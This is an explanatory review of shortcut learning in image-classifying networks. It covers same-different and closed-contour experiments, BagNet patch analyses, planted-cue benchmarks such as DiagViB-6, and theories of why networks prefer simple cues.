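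The Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which receives two objects as separate pictures, relied on a shortcut. Its designers had reported perfect generalisation to new icons, but Puebla and Bowers found that it learned the shape-comparison task only when each object was centred in its picture. Matching pictures are then identical pixel for pixel, so a network can compare whole pictures without locating the objects.

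### Three relations, and what the networks learned instead

In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests on three relations, using AlexNet and ResNet-50, both pretrained on photographs.

In the first experiment, the networks judged whether two rounded shapes were the same apart from size and position. In the second, each picture contained one closed outline, 22 open fragments and a red dot, and the networks judged whether the dot was inside the closed outline. In the third, each picture contained two polygons, one with a red dot in its centre, and the networks judged whether the dotted polygon had more or fewer sides than the other.

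These are the scores when training could change all the weights:

| Relation | Test pictures | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | The training shapes in new pictures | 82% | 56% |
| Same or different | New shapes drawn in the same way | 58% | 45% |
| Same or different | Rectangles of equal or different proportions | 50% | 50% |
| Inside or outside | New pictures of the training kind | 74% | 99.8% |
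| Inside or outside | Outlines with more bends | 63% | 77% |
| Inside or outside | Squares | 65% | 60% |
| Inside or outside | A much larger closed outline | 57% | 60% |
| More or fewer sides | Polygons with 3 to 5 sides | 99.7% | 100% |
| More or fewer sides | Polygons with 6, 8 or 10 sides | 50% | 50% |

People did far better on the same pictures, although the samples were small. In the first two experiments, six participants learned each rule from feedback on 150 pictures, and their accuracy did not drop significantly on the new shapes.

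The first experiment is less informative about SVRT than it looks, because Baker and colleagues generated its 20,000 pictures from only 20 shapes. These can form 190 pairs of different shapes and 20 matching pairs, so AlexNet could have reached 82% by learning which pairs count as "same". That would fit Ricci and colleagues' conclusion that convolutional networks solve same-different tasks by rote memorisation. But the SVRT networks passed tests with newly drawn shapes, which they could not have memorised.

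ResNet-50 probably failed in this experiment because of its training. The same type of network, trained on thousands of different outlines, scored 99% on SVRT's problem 19, which also involves resized shapes. Baker and colleagues suggest that AlexNet did better because its fully connected layers help it relate distant parts of a picture.

AlexNet classified every pair of rectangles as "same", which gives 50% accuracy. Its scores could still contain information about the right answer. Matching rectangles might have received slightly higher "same" scores than non-matching ones, with all the scores above the cut-off the network had learned for rounded shapes. Ranking the pictures by score would show whether they did.

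In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues kept the outside dots away from the edge of the picture, because a dot inside a closed outline is rarely near the edge and the difference could have given away the answer. They suspected that the networks instead classified a dot as "inside" whenever it was near a line. To test this, they drew larger outlines, in which a dot could be inside but far from any line. Accuracy fell, but when they tried every possible dot position in a sample picture, AlexNet's errors did not vary with the distance to the nearest line, and the researchers could not identify the cue.

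The third experiment has a leak that is easier to calculate. With three to five sides, a dotted triangle always has fewer sides than the other polygon and a dotted pentagon always has more. Only a dotted square requires a look at the other polygon. If all combinations are equally common, a network that examines only the dotted polygon is right on two thirds of the pictures and guesses correctly on half of the rest, which gives

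2/3 + 1/6 = 83%.

When Baker and colleagues retrained only AlexNet's last layer, the network scored 84.4%, so it may have learned little beyond this. The fully retrained networks had to learn something else to reach 100%, but they could have learned a separate answer for each of the six possible combinations, without any general concept of "more".

Baker and colleagues propose that the networks used the angles at the corners, which are 60° in a triangle and 108° in a pentagon. The results on new polygons fit this explanation well. Polygons with six, eight and ten sides have angles of 120°, 135° and 144°, all wider than a pentagon's. A network that associates wide angles near the dot with "more" would output "more" for all of them, as the fully retrained AlexNet did.

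Choosing different polygons cannot remove this leak completely, because the polygon with the fewest sides can never be the one with more. But a designer can avoid the leak in the test by using only pictures in which the dot is in a square. A network that uses only the dotted polygon then scores 50%, although a network could still have learned the answers for a square with a triangle and a square with a pentagon.

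One of the 12 people in this experiment also did well in training and badly on the new polygons. Baker and colleagues think this participant may have learned a list of combinations. So a person who can count sides may still learn a shortcut when the training pictures allow it, and a learner that fails a generalisation test may still be able to learn the rule.

### Replies from pretraining and meta-learning

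Tartaglini and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks could learn a more general rule from better training. They took CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, and trained it further on a same-different task. Puebla and Bowers say the model generalised to seven types of shapes from their own 2022 study, but they object that Tartaglini and colleagues left out four of the hardest types.

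When Puebla and Bowers trained a CLIP model on SVRT shapes and tested it on all 13 new types, it averaged 72.7%, only about four points above ResNet-50. This shows that pretraining on a huge collection of captioned pictures is not enough by itself to make SVRT training generalise. It does not directly refute the other study, which used different training shapes.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), Gupta, Rane and colleagues changed the training procedure instead. They used plain convolutional networks with up to six convolutional layers and no pretraining. Their pictures came from SVRT's problem 1 and nine of Puebla and Bowers's picture types.

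In ordinary training, each adjustment of the weights reduces the errors on the pictures the network has just processed. In meta-learning, each adjustment is meant to make the network better at learning from a few examples. Gupta and colleagues divided the pictures into small sets of a single type. A copy of the network practises on four to ten labelled pictures, then answers questions about three others. If θ stands for the starting weights, L for the loss on the practice pictures and α for the size of the step, practice changes the weights to

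φ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The procedure then adjusts θ so that φ, the weights after practice, would do better on the other three pictures. A feature that helps only with the practice pictures brings no benefit, which should favour more general rules.

With ordinary training on the same pictures, the networks stayed near chance on most types. With meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten. Gupta and colleagues then left one type at a time out of training and tested the network on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher on seven of the ten types and lower on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Lines were the hardest, but the network was still consistently above chance on them, whereas Puebla and Bowers's ResNets had been at chance.

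This is good evidence that a small convolutional network can learn a comparison rule that works on more than one kind of shape. However, Gupta and colleagues' test was easier than the earlier ones. Their network was apparently trained on a few labelled pictures of the new type before the test, while Puebla and Bowers's networks got none. The training set also still contained several kinds of polygon after one was left out. Testing the network without the extra training would show how much it had already learned about the new shapes.

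The scrambled shapes may also contain a leak. Ordinary training failed on most types, but a network with only two convolutional layers scored 99% on this one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the straight, right-angled lines in these pictures made them easier. Puebla and Bowers's description suggests another reason, which is that they draw regular polygons but break one of the two shapes into displaced pieces. If both shapes in every matching pair are intact, a broken outline always means "different", and the network can answer without comparing the shapes. Checking the "same" pictures for broken shapes would show whether this leak exists.

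## Closed outlines detected from line endings, 2018 to 2021

A broken outline may accidentally give away the answer in the scrambled-shapes test, but in another set of generated pictures, the task itself is to tell broken outlines from unbroken ones. According to *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, ResNet-50 learned this task almost perfectly. A second network, which could only use small patches of the picture and could not follow an outline around, still got nearly 90% right by relying on a difference between line endings that the designers had not intended. ResNet-50 apparently did not depend on that difference, so finding a leak with one network does not show that another network uses it.

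### Why closure seemed to need the whole picture

A closed outline is a line that returns to its starting point. To check this, a person apparently has to follow the line all the way round. Psychologists call the joining of separate pieces of line into one shape *contour integration*, and they think it relies at least partly on information from distant parts of the picture. The researchers expected convolutional networks to struggle with this because most of the networks' layers process local information, as they explain in a popular account in The Gradient.

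Zhang, Watkins and Kenyon (2018), in *Can Deep Learning Learn the Principle of Closed Contour Detection?*, reported that convolutional networks generalise to some extent when detecting closed contours but fail when the pictures vary too much. They concluded that the networks had not learned the principle, and argued that the task requires lateral interactions, which are connections between units in the same layer. Such connections are common in biological vision, but ordinary convolutional networks lack them. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, found that ordinary convolutional networks trained to detect contours can link separate pieces of line much as people do. This makes it less likely that lateral connections are essential, although linking pieces of line is not quite the same as checking that an outline closes.

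An early version of the outline test suggested that people and networks can reach similar scores by different methods. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing the ability of humans and DNNs to recognise closed contours*, took a network that had learned to classify photographs and trained only a new output stage on its existing features. With black lines on plain grey, the network scored 91% and people scored 92%. With photographs behind the lines, the network's score fell to 64% and people's to 71%. Changing the lines from black to white raised people's score on the photographs to 82%, but the network stayed at 64%.

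A network can sometimes tell whether a line is closed without using the whole picture. If the picture contains only one line, the line is closed exactly when it has no ends, and an end fits inside a small patch. A network could therefore search patch by patch for an end and never follow the line. Other lines with ends of their own make the task harder, but only if their ends look the same as those of an open outline. The network then has to find out which line an end belongs to.

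### How the generator draws an outline

The pictures in the 2021 study are 256 pixels on a side, with black lines on grey. Each has one main outline made of three to nine straight segments. The generator places each corner at a random angle and distance from a central point, then connects the corners in order. To make an open version, it replaces one corner with two unconnected points at the same angle, 20 to 50 pixels apart.

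It then adds 10 to 25 distractors, which the study calls flankers. Each is one straight segment or two segments of equal length joined at an angle of at least 45°. Every segment is between 32 and 64 pixels long. The generator cuts off any part of a distractor that extends past the picture's border.

Funke and colleagues took some care to avoid leaks. Both classes have a main outline, so their pictures contain a similar amount of line. The generator also makes the pictures in pairs, one closed and one open, with exactly the same distractors, so the distractors alone can't reveal the class.

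The varying number of distractors also hides the most obvious cue, the number of free ends. Each distractor has two ends, and an open outline adds two more. If every number of distractors from 10 to 25 is equally common, a closed picture has between 20 and 50 free ends and an open one between 22 and 52. The two distributions differ in only one of 16 equally likely values, so the total variation distance between them is 1/16, and the best accuracy from counting ends is

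1/2 + 1/32 = 53%.

A network that scores much higher has to distinguish the ends of the main outline from those of the distractors or use other information.

### People and ResNet-50

In each trial, the researchers showed one of 19 people two pictures for a tenth of a second each and asked which one contained a closed outline. The participants were right 88.4% of the time. ResNet-50, already trained on photographs, was trained further on 14,000 of the generated pictures and scored 99.95% on new ones, or about three errors in 5,600.

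These scores are not directly comparable, because people chose between two pictures and the network judged one at a time. Choosing is easier. In the standard model of such experiments, each picture produces an impression of how closed it looks, and these impressions follow a bell curve within each class. If the averages of the two classes are d standard deviations apart, then

accuracy with two pictures = Φ(d/√2),

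accuracy with one picture = Φ(d/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An accuracy of 88.4% with two pictures corresponds to a d of about 1.7, which gives only about 80% with one. On the other hand, people had very little time. With unlimited time, they would presumably make few mistakes on pictures this simple.

### Fifteen altered test sets

Funke and colleagues then tested ResNet-50 on 15 new sets of pictures without further training:

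| Change to the pictures | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No distractors | High |
| More segments in the main outline | High |
| Distractors with one long and one short segment | High |
| Curved outline, 50 or 100 pixels across, no distractors (two sets) | High |
| Curved outline, with a dashed closed curve as a distractor | High |
| Curved outline, with one to four open curves as distractors | High |
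| Curved outline, 150 pixels across, no distractors | Moderately lower |
| Pure black and grey pixels, without smoothed edges | Lower |
| Different line widths (three sets) | At or near chance |
| Different line colours (two sets) | At or near chance |
| Dashed curved outline | At or near chance |

For each set, they also reset the cut-off between "open" and "closed" to the value that gave the highest accuracy. A change that only made the network rate every picture as somewhat more open would therefore not have lowered its score. Baker and colleagues' rectangle test did not rule out such a shift.

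Funke and colleagues conclude from the failures that the network probably solves the task differently from people. The best example is white lines, on which people scored 90.5% and the network was close to chance. But the people had practised on 48 white-line trials with feedback, whereas the network had no practice with them. Changes in line width and colour could also prevent the network from detecting the lines at all, as may have happened with Puebla and Bowers's filled shapes. In that case, the failures would be weak evidence of whether it had learned closure.

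The dashed outlines are a questionable test because even the closed version has 20 gaps, each taking up 9° of the circle. The open version has an additional gap of 60°. A network that applied the rule strictly would classify both versions as open and score 50%.

Some of the successes are just as hard to interpret. When there are no distractors, a network can succeed by detecting any free end, so those three high scores do not show that it followed the outline. Its success on the set with a dashed distractor does not show this either, because the dashes add the same number of ends to every picture and the new cut-off compensates for them. Counting ends would also explain the failure on dashed outlines, since a wide gap removes about three dashes, leaving the open version with fewer ends than the closed one.

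The set with open curves as distractors is more informative. If the number of these curves is equally likely to be one, two, three or four, counting ends gives an accuracy of at most 62.5% (1/2 + 1/8). ResNet-50 had high accuracy on this set and 99.95% on the original pictures, so it must have used more than the number of ends. It may have learned to recognise closed loops up to a certain size, which would also fit its lower score on the largest outlines.

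### A network restricted to small patches

To test whether the task could be solved from local information, Funke and colleagues used BagNet-33. Brendel and Bethge (2019) had designed this network to be easier to interpret, as described in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. It is a ResNet-50 in which one-by-one filters replace most of the three-by-three filters. A one-by-one filter does not combine neighbouring positions, so each value in the final grid depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels.

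BagNet gives every patch a score for each class and then takes the average. For two classes, one score is enough:

picture score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/N,

where sᵢ is the score of patch i and N is the number of patches. In the outline test, a positive score is evidence for "open" and a negative one for "closed". The score of a patch does not depend on where it is or what the other patches contain. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of one.

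Because the final score is a simple average of the patch scores, a map of those scores shows exactly how much each part of the picture contributed. In an ordinary network, the effect of one part can depend on all the others, so researchers have to estimate it. On photographs, BagNet's maps revealed several odd cues. For example, BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch one tend to hold it up for the camera.

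Small patches contain a lot of information about a photograph's class. BagNet-33 included the correct class in its top five guesses 87.6% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes. Patches of just 17 by 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet's accuracy.

### The short segment at the end of the line

Funke and colleagues trained BagNet-33 on the outline task, and it reached close to 90% accuracy. It could not have followed the outlines, because its design does not connect distant patches.

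In the maps of patch scores, most patches scored near zero, but open outlines produced many more patches with positive scores. The maps indicated that the network instead often detected an open outline by a free end on a short segment. Distractor segments are at least 32 pixels long, while segments of the main outline can be shorter. A free end on a 20-pixel segment, for example, can therefore only belong to an open main outline, unless the border has cut off a distractor.

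*The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception* (Borowski, Funke and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the same experiments, describes the cue as several edges close to an endpoint. This is probably the same cue, because when the last segment is short, a patch around the endpoint also includes the corner and part of the next segment.

The leak comes from combining short segments in the outline with a minimum length for distractors. Either setting would be harmless if it applied to both the outline and the distractors. An audit of the distractors alone would find no difference between the classes, because the paired pictures have identical distractors.

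How often would the cue have to occur to explain a score of 90%? Suppose BagNet answered "open" whenever it found a short end segment and "closed" otherwise. If a fraction s of open outlines have one and closed pictures never do, then

accuracy = 1/2 + s/2,

so 90% would require a short end segment in 80% of open outlines. Funke and colleagues do not report the actual share, but it can be counted from the generator's output. An outline with only three segments will often have long ones, so the share may be well below 80%, in which case BagNet must have used other local cues as well. The gap itself is a possible candidate, since both of its ends often fit into one patch. It would be an unreliable cue, though, because with 20 to 50 distractor ends in the picture, two of them will often be just as close together by chance.

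Like an answers-only score, BagNet's 90% is a lower limit on the leak, because another patch network, or BagNet with better training, might detect local cues that this one did not.

### Whether ResNet-50 used the same cue

ResNet-50 could also have learned to look for short end segments, since it is closely related to BagNet and the cue was in the training pictures of both. Funke and colleagues checked this by running BagNet on the 15 altered sets as well.

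BagNet and ResNet-50 did well on different sets. They differed most strikingly when the distractors had one long and one short segment, so that both classes contained short segments with free ends. BagNet failed on these images, but ResNet-50 still did well. Funke and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 did not depend heavily on the cue BagNet used.

BagNet's failure is to be expected if it was adding up evidence from short ends. If half of the distractors have a short segment with a free end, a typical picture contains about nine such ends, give or take three, and an open outline adds at most two. Even with the best cut-off, counting short ends would then give an accuracy of only about 56% if the outline adds one and 63% if it adds two.

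ResNet-50 made ten passes over a fixed set of 14,000 pictures, whereas BagNet trained for 100 rounds with new pictures in each. A ResNet-50 trained like BagNet might have learned something else. ResNet-50's success on these distractors shows that it did not need short ends as a cue, but it could still have used them as one of several cues and done without them when they became unreliable.

Borowski and colleagues had also found that changes in brightness almost too small to notice could change ResNet-50's answers. They argue that if the network used the same features as people, such a change should also make an open outline look closed to a person. The result suggests a difference from human vision, but it does not help to identify the cue, because networks that classify photographs are vulnerable to similar changes.

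A patch network is therefore most useful for finding possible shortcuts. *Patch Shortcuts* (2021) uses this approach on photographs with labelled regions, including street scenes. It looks for patches that strongly support BagNet's answer "car" but do not show a car, then builds a test set for each patch to check whether it also misleads the network under investigation. BagNet is convenient because it scores all the patches in one pass, while covering up parts of the picture one at a time would require running the network under investigation many times.

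For the outlines, a more precise test of this kind would change only the end segments. The generator could draw each open outline twice, once with a short end segment and once with that segment lengthened to 40 pixels, keeping everything else as similar as possible. If ResNet-50's score for "open" drops when the segment is longer, the network is using the cue to some extent, even if its final answers stay correct.

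### Training with short distractors

The obvious fix is to include short segments among the distractors from the start and retrain both networks. If BagNet's accuracy then fell to about 50%, it would have been relying mainly on the short end segments. If it still scored well above chance, the pictures would contain another local leak, which new maps of the patch scores might reveal.

A high score after retraining ResNet-50 would show that the network can learn the task without this cue but, as with the retrained networks of 2016, would not show how the original network worked.

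Funke and colleagues do not report this experiment. In their appendix, they describe a different retraining, in which they put photographs of varying contrast behind the lines to see whether a harder task would make ResNet-50 more robust. The network's accuracy changed on some of the altered sets. But the photographs do not change the segments' lengths, so the leak would remain.

Short distractors alone would not make the task depend on closure either. A distractor has at most two segments and therefore at most one corner, while an open main outline has at least three segments and at least two corners. Any line with a free end and two corners must therefore be an open main outline, and every open picture contains one. A network that could recognise such a line would be right every time without checking whether anything closes.

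BagNet could rarely use this cue, because a free end and two corners seldom fit into a patch of 33 pixels, but ResNet-50 has no such limit. The cue is still present in the pictures with one short and one long distractor segment, so it could explain why ResNet-50 did well where BagNet failed. The main evidence against this explanation is ResNet-50's success with open curves as distractors. These are long, bent lines with free ends, so a network that treated every such line as a sign of an open outline should have done badly. However, the main outline may have stood out by its size, since the generator normally draws curved outlines 50 to 100 pixels across and drew these distractors 50 pixels across.

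A generator could remove both this leak and the difference in the number of ends by rearranging the same lines. It would start with a closed outline next to a long open line, cut each once, and join the outline's two loose ends to the two made by cutting the line, which produces a single, longer open line. The original and rearranged pictures both have two free ends and almost the same segments and corners, but only the original contains a closed outline. To keep the joins from becoming a new cue, the generator would have to make them look alike in both classes, for example by including similar near-misses between other lines. A network would then have to determine which pieces are connected, much as in tasks that require following a drawn line from one end to the other.

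In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to pictures of objects. They used an image-generating model to make pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. There are nine kinds of object, and a network gets credit only if it recognises both pictures in a pair, which random guessing would achieve about once in 81 attempts. A network that judged the pieces separately and ignored their arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures and never get credit.

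The seams between the pieces could still leak the answer, because rearranging the pieces changes which edges meet. Doshi and colleagues used BagNet as a control because its patches extend across the seams, and it stayed near chance. Some other networks did much better. Two networks of the same basic design had almost equal accuracy on photographs, about 75% and 76%, but the one trained on captioned images recognised both pictures in 78% of the pairs, while the one trained on labelled photographs did so in only 24%.

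BagNet's failure on the anagrams is weaker evidence against a leak than failure on the outline test would have been. Funke and colleagues trained BagNet on their own pictures, so it could learn any local cues the generator had left. Doshi and colleagues used a BagNet trained only on photographs. Their control is appropriate for comparing networks that have never trained on the anagrams, because those networks couldn't use a cue that exists only in these pictures. If researchers trained networks on the anagrams, they would have to train BagNet on them too to rule out a leak at the seams.

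## Experiments that plant a cue on purpose, 2020 to 2026

In the outline test, researchers had to infer the cue from a network's errors, and for ResNet-50 they never identified it. Experimenters who plant a cue themselves already know what it is, decide how often it agrees with the rule, and can draw test pictures in which the two disagree. Such experiments can measure how strongly networks favor an easy cue, how much counter-evidence changes that bias, and whether a different training procedure can compensate for a flawed generator, though they can't reveal which leaks an existing benchmark contains.

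### Matched and conflict pictures

Suppose a generator labels pictures by shape, but gives every training square a striped texture and every training triangle a dotted one. In a *matched picture*, such as a striped square, the cue (texture) and the rule (shape) give the same answer. In a *conflict picture*, such as a dotted square, they give different answers. A network that uses shape gets both kinds right, while one that uses texture gets every matched picture right and every conflict picture wrong.

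A conflict score near zero is therefore good evidence that a network follows the cue, whereas a score at chance might only mean that it can't interpret the pictures. Mixing matched and conflict pictures hides this difference. With the stars and moons, random positions produced about as many matched pictures as conflict ones, so a network that followed position perfectly scored about the same as one that guessed.

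Conflict pictures, in which two cues indicate different categories, show which cue a network follows but not whether it could also have used the other. To test this, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, added pictures that contained only one cue. Their figures were made of coloured patches and had a planted cue, such as a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, that identified the category as reliably as the overall shape did. ResNet-50 favoured the planted cue on conflict pictures, but in three of the four experiments it also scored above chance on shape alone.

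People in the same three experiments relied on shape instead. They scored at chance on the planted cue, even when all of the training pictures contained the cue and only 80% contained the shape, although some people did use the cue when it was the colour of the whole figure. In a follow-up without informative shapes, people who were told to look for a single patch or the colour of one segment still scored at chance. So a designer who looks through a benchmark's pictures could easily miss a leak that a network uses.

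Conflict pictures can also mislead if one cue is hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined a popular set of 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In one, an elephant texture makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable, so the answer "elephant" would not show a preference for texture. They also object to the usual score, the share of shape answers among all answers that fit either cue. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

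A conflict score also doesn't capture everything a network has learned. In 2020, Shah and colleagues joined images of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of a car or truck, so that the digit and the vehicle predicted the label equally well. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and reports that the strongest components of trained networks do respond to the vehicles, so a network can apparently learn a cue that doesn't affect its answers.

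### Counter-evidence in DiagViB-6

*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) presents a generator that controls six factors of an image: the position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture of a single object. The shapes are handwritten digits. In each experiment the network must predict the value of one factor, and the generator can tie a second factor to it as a planted cue. Each factor takes three values, so a pair of factors has nine combinations. For example, the digits 2, 3 and 4 can each be blue, green or red.

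When all nine combinations of the two factors' values were equally common, ResNet-18 scored at least 99% on every factor except texture, where it scored 62%. Eulig and colleagues then paired each value of the first factor with a different value of the second and tested the network on the six combinations it had never seen. With hue as the cue, its accuracy on shape fell to zero.

When one factor worked as a shortcut for another, the reverse was not true, and the two accuracies added up to about 100%. This is mostly arithmetic. If every 2 in the training set is blue and every 4 is red, naming the digit and naming the hue are the same training task with different labels. Given a red 2, the network can output "2, blue" or "4, red", and either answer is right for one task and wrong for the other. The sum falls below 100% only when the network outputs the third class, which is wrong for both.

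Eulig and colleagues provided counter-evidence in two ways. One was to add new combinations to the training pictures. These are ResNet-18's results for naming an object's size, with hue as the cue. The middle column assumes that all the combinations in training are equally common:

| Combinations in training | Pictures that break the original pairing | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
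| 3 | 0% | 1% |
| 4 | 25% | 19% |
| 5 | 40% | 42% |
| 6 | 50% | 53% |

The other method, which worked far better, was to include a small share of training pictures that broke the pairing, spread over all six remaining combinations. When these made up 5% of the training set, or about 2,200 of 43,740 pictures, accuracy on shape with hue as the cue rose from zero to 98%. At 10%, texture was the only factor for which the network still relied on shortcuts.

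Covering all the combinations seems to matter more than the number of counterexamples, which would explain why 5% achieves more than 50%. In the first method, the test consists entirely of combinations that never occur in training. If no small object in training was green, a network can learn that green rules out "small". It will then be right throughout training and wrong on every small green object in the test. In the second method, every combination occurs in training, so hue never rules out an answer.

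A third design tied only one value. For example, every 2 was blue, while the 3s and 4s came in both red and green. Eulig and colleagues compare this to school buses that are always yellow and cars that come in many other colours, and argue that a good vision system should learn from the cars that colour doesn't determine shape. The networks barely learned this. ResNet-18's accuracy on the tied value improved by an average of 2 percentage points for shape and 27 for lightness, though the lightness result had a standard deviation of 21.

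The network could classify every training picture correctly by answering "2" for anything blue and otherwise telling 3 from 4, without learning what a 2 looks like. To prevent this, a designer has to vary the cue within every class.

### Why networks prefer some cues

When several cues predict the answer equally well, networks still rely on some more than others, in a fairly regular order. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tied colour, size, shape and orientation to the same three labels, so that any one cue was enough for a perfect score. They trained a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and combines information across all of them. All three mainly used colour. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the label, the networks mainly used size instead, so removing the strongest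 leak from a benchmark may only lead a network to use the next strongest.

Scimeca and colleagues then looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue with less than 1% error on the training pictures. Colour needed about 1,200 adjustable weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. This matches the networks' order of preference among the cues. The researchers argue that many more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

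In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that tests on an untrained network can partly predict which cue it will prefer after training. They passed pictures through a network with random weights and trained a simple classifier to read off the colour, shape or texture from the result. Colour was the easiest to read off and texture the hardest. When they made two of these cues predict the label perfectly, the trained network mainly represented the one that had been easier to read off before training. A designer could use this as a quick check for cues that a network is likely to pick up.

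The order of colour, shape and texture can vary between experiments. Texture never worked as a shortcut in DiagViB-6, where ResNet-18 had trouble identifying it even without a competing cue. In other experiments, where the textures are easier to tell apart, networks readily follow texture. Eulig and colleagues describe their choice of values for each factor as arbitrary.

One explanation for the preference is speed. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a standard simplified model of training, in which the error associated with each feature shrinks separately:

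remaining error = e^(−ηλt),

where t is the training time, η the size of the training steps and λ a number that depends on the feature, the network and the data. If λ is ten times larger for a planted cue than for the intended rule, then by the time the cue's error has fallen to 1%, the rule's error is still at 63%. By then, the cue may already classify most training pictures correctly, leaving little error to push the weights towards the rule. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses this effect, called gradient starvation, to explain why networks settle on a few coarse patterns in texture pictures although the fine detail is more predictive.

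The number of training pictures matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. The description consists of a rule, which takes L bits to write down, and corrections for the cases the rule doesn't predict, which take an average of D bits per picture. With N pictures, the total is L + ND. A complicated rule therefore becomes worthwhile when

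N > (L_rule − L_cue)/(D_cue − D_rule).

For example, suppose there are two classes, the intended rule is always right, and the rule takes 1,000 bits more to write down than the cue. If the cue agrees with the rule in 95% of the pictures, relying on the cue takes about 0.29 extra bits per picture, so the rule becomes worthwhile at about 3,500 pictures. If they agree in 99%, the threshold rises to about 12,400 pictures. If they always agree, the rule never becomes worthwhile. This fits the complete failures in DiagViB-6 when the pairing had no exceptions.

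Marty and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits with planted colours and watermarks. They trained networks on sets of different sizes and recorded the size at which the networks switched from one cue to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. But they measured a cue's complexity by how quickly a network learns it when it is the only cue, so the theory predicts which cue a network will use without explaining why colour is easier to learn than shape.

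The same calculation helps to interpret a result from Hermann and Lampinen, who used lists of ones and zeros instead of pictures. Their network preferred an easy cue that was right 80% of the time to a difficult one that was right 90% of the time. The difficult cue would save about a quarter of a bit per example, or 65 bits over their 256 training examples. If the difficult cue takes over 65 more bits to describe than the easy one, the easy cue is the better choice by this standard, and more examples might have reversed the preference.

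A network's bias toward the more available cue also depends on its architecture. Hermann and colleagues proved that a simplified two-layer network has no such bias if its units are linear, but does if they use a common nonlinear function. In their experiments, deeper networks had a stronger bias.

### An unreliable texture at the start of training

If networks settle on whatever reduces the error first, making the cue unreliable early in training might help. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (June 2026) tests this idea. The first task has four shapes and four textures, and the network has to name the shape. The researchers vary the *cue precision*, the probability that the texture matches the shape.

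When the texture was highly predictive, the small convolutional network scored 89.4% on matched pictures and 5.6% on conflict pictures, where it followed the texture 87.9% of the time. Training it on random textures first raised its conflict score to 81.2% and barely changed its matched score, which was 87.7%.

A small vision transformer scored 100% on matched pictures and 3.8% on conflict pictures after ordinary training. When training began with a mixture of pictures that emphasised structure, it scored 64.3% on conflict pictures and followed the texture on only 12.8%. Its answer fitted neither the shape nor the texture on the remaining 23% or so, which means it had largely stopped using the shortcut but hadn't fully learned the rule. Because the two networks were prepared differently, these results don't show which benefits more from a change in training order.

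In two larger experiments, the researchers kept existing networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their output. One used textured digits and the other used photographs with a texture laid over them, each with ten classes. These are the average scores:

| Texture matches the class | Digits, matched | Digits, conflict | Photographs, matched | Photographs, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
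| 10% of the time (chance) | 61.7% | 58.9% | 57.9% | 56.9% |
| 25% | 76.6% | 56.8% | 72.0% | 55.2% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 50.5% | 84.0% | 50.8% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% | 91.3% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 11.4% |
| 100%, degraded pictures | 87.3% | 3.8% | 83.6% | 5.6% |

As the texture becomes more reliable, the matched score rises and the conflict score falls. On a benchmark with only matched pictures, the classifier would therefore appear to improve steadily while getting worse at the intended task.

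The last row shows why degrading the pictures, for instance by blurring them, is a poor substitute for making the texture unpredictive. A blurred stripe still identifies the class every time if the network can tell it from a blurred dot. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, blurring makes the cue less available but, unlike random textures, no less predictive. Blurring can also remove details of the object that the network needs for the intended rule, which may be why, on photographs, the classifier did even worse on conflict pictures after training on degraded pictures than after training on clear ones.

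The classifiers trained on less reliable textures might have simply learned less of everything, so the researchers compared classifiers with almost equal scores on matched pictures. Two of these used the output of the same vision transformer. The one trained with 50% matching textures scored 89.4% on matched pictures and 72.5% on conflict pictures, while the one trained on degraded pictures scored 89.1% and 3.7%.

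### Changing the training order or repairing the generator

The benefit of early training can disappear quickly. When the researchers trained whole networks on the photographs, those that began with textures at chance level scored 30.5% on conflict pictures. After one more pass through pictures with highly predictive textures, they scored 4.7%, and after 48 passes they scored zero.

These networks had not learned to recognise the objects very well, so their accuracy had little room to fall. On digits, which are easier, a small convolutional network first trained with 25% matching textures still scored 63.3% on conflict pictures after one pass with biased textures, and a small attention-based network scored 95.4%. A well-learned rule may therefore last longer, though one pass is a short test.

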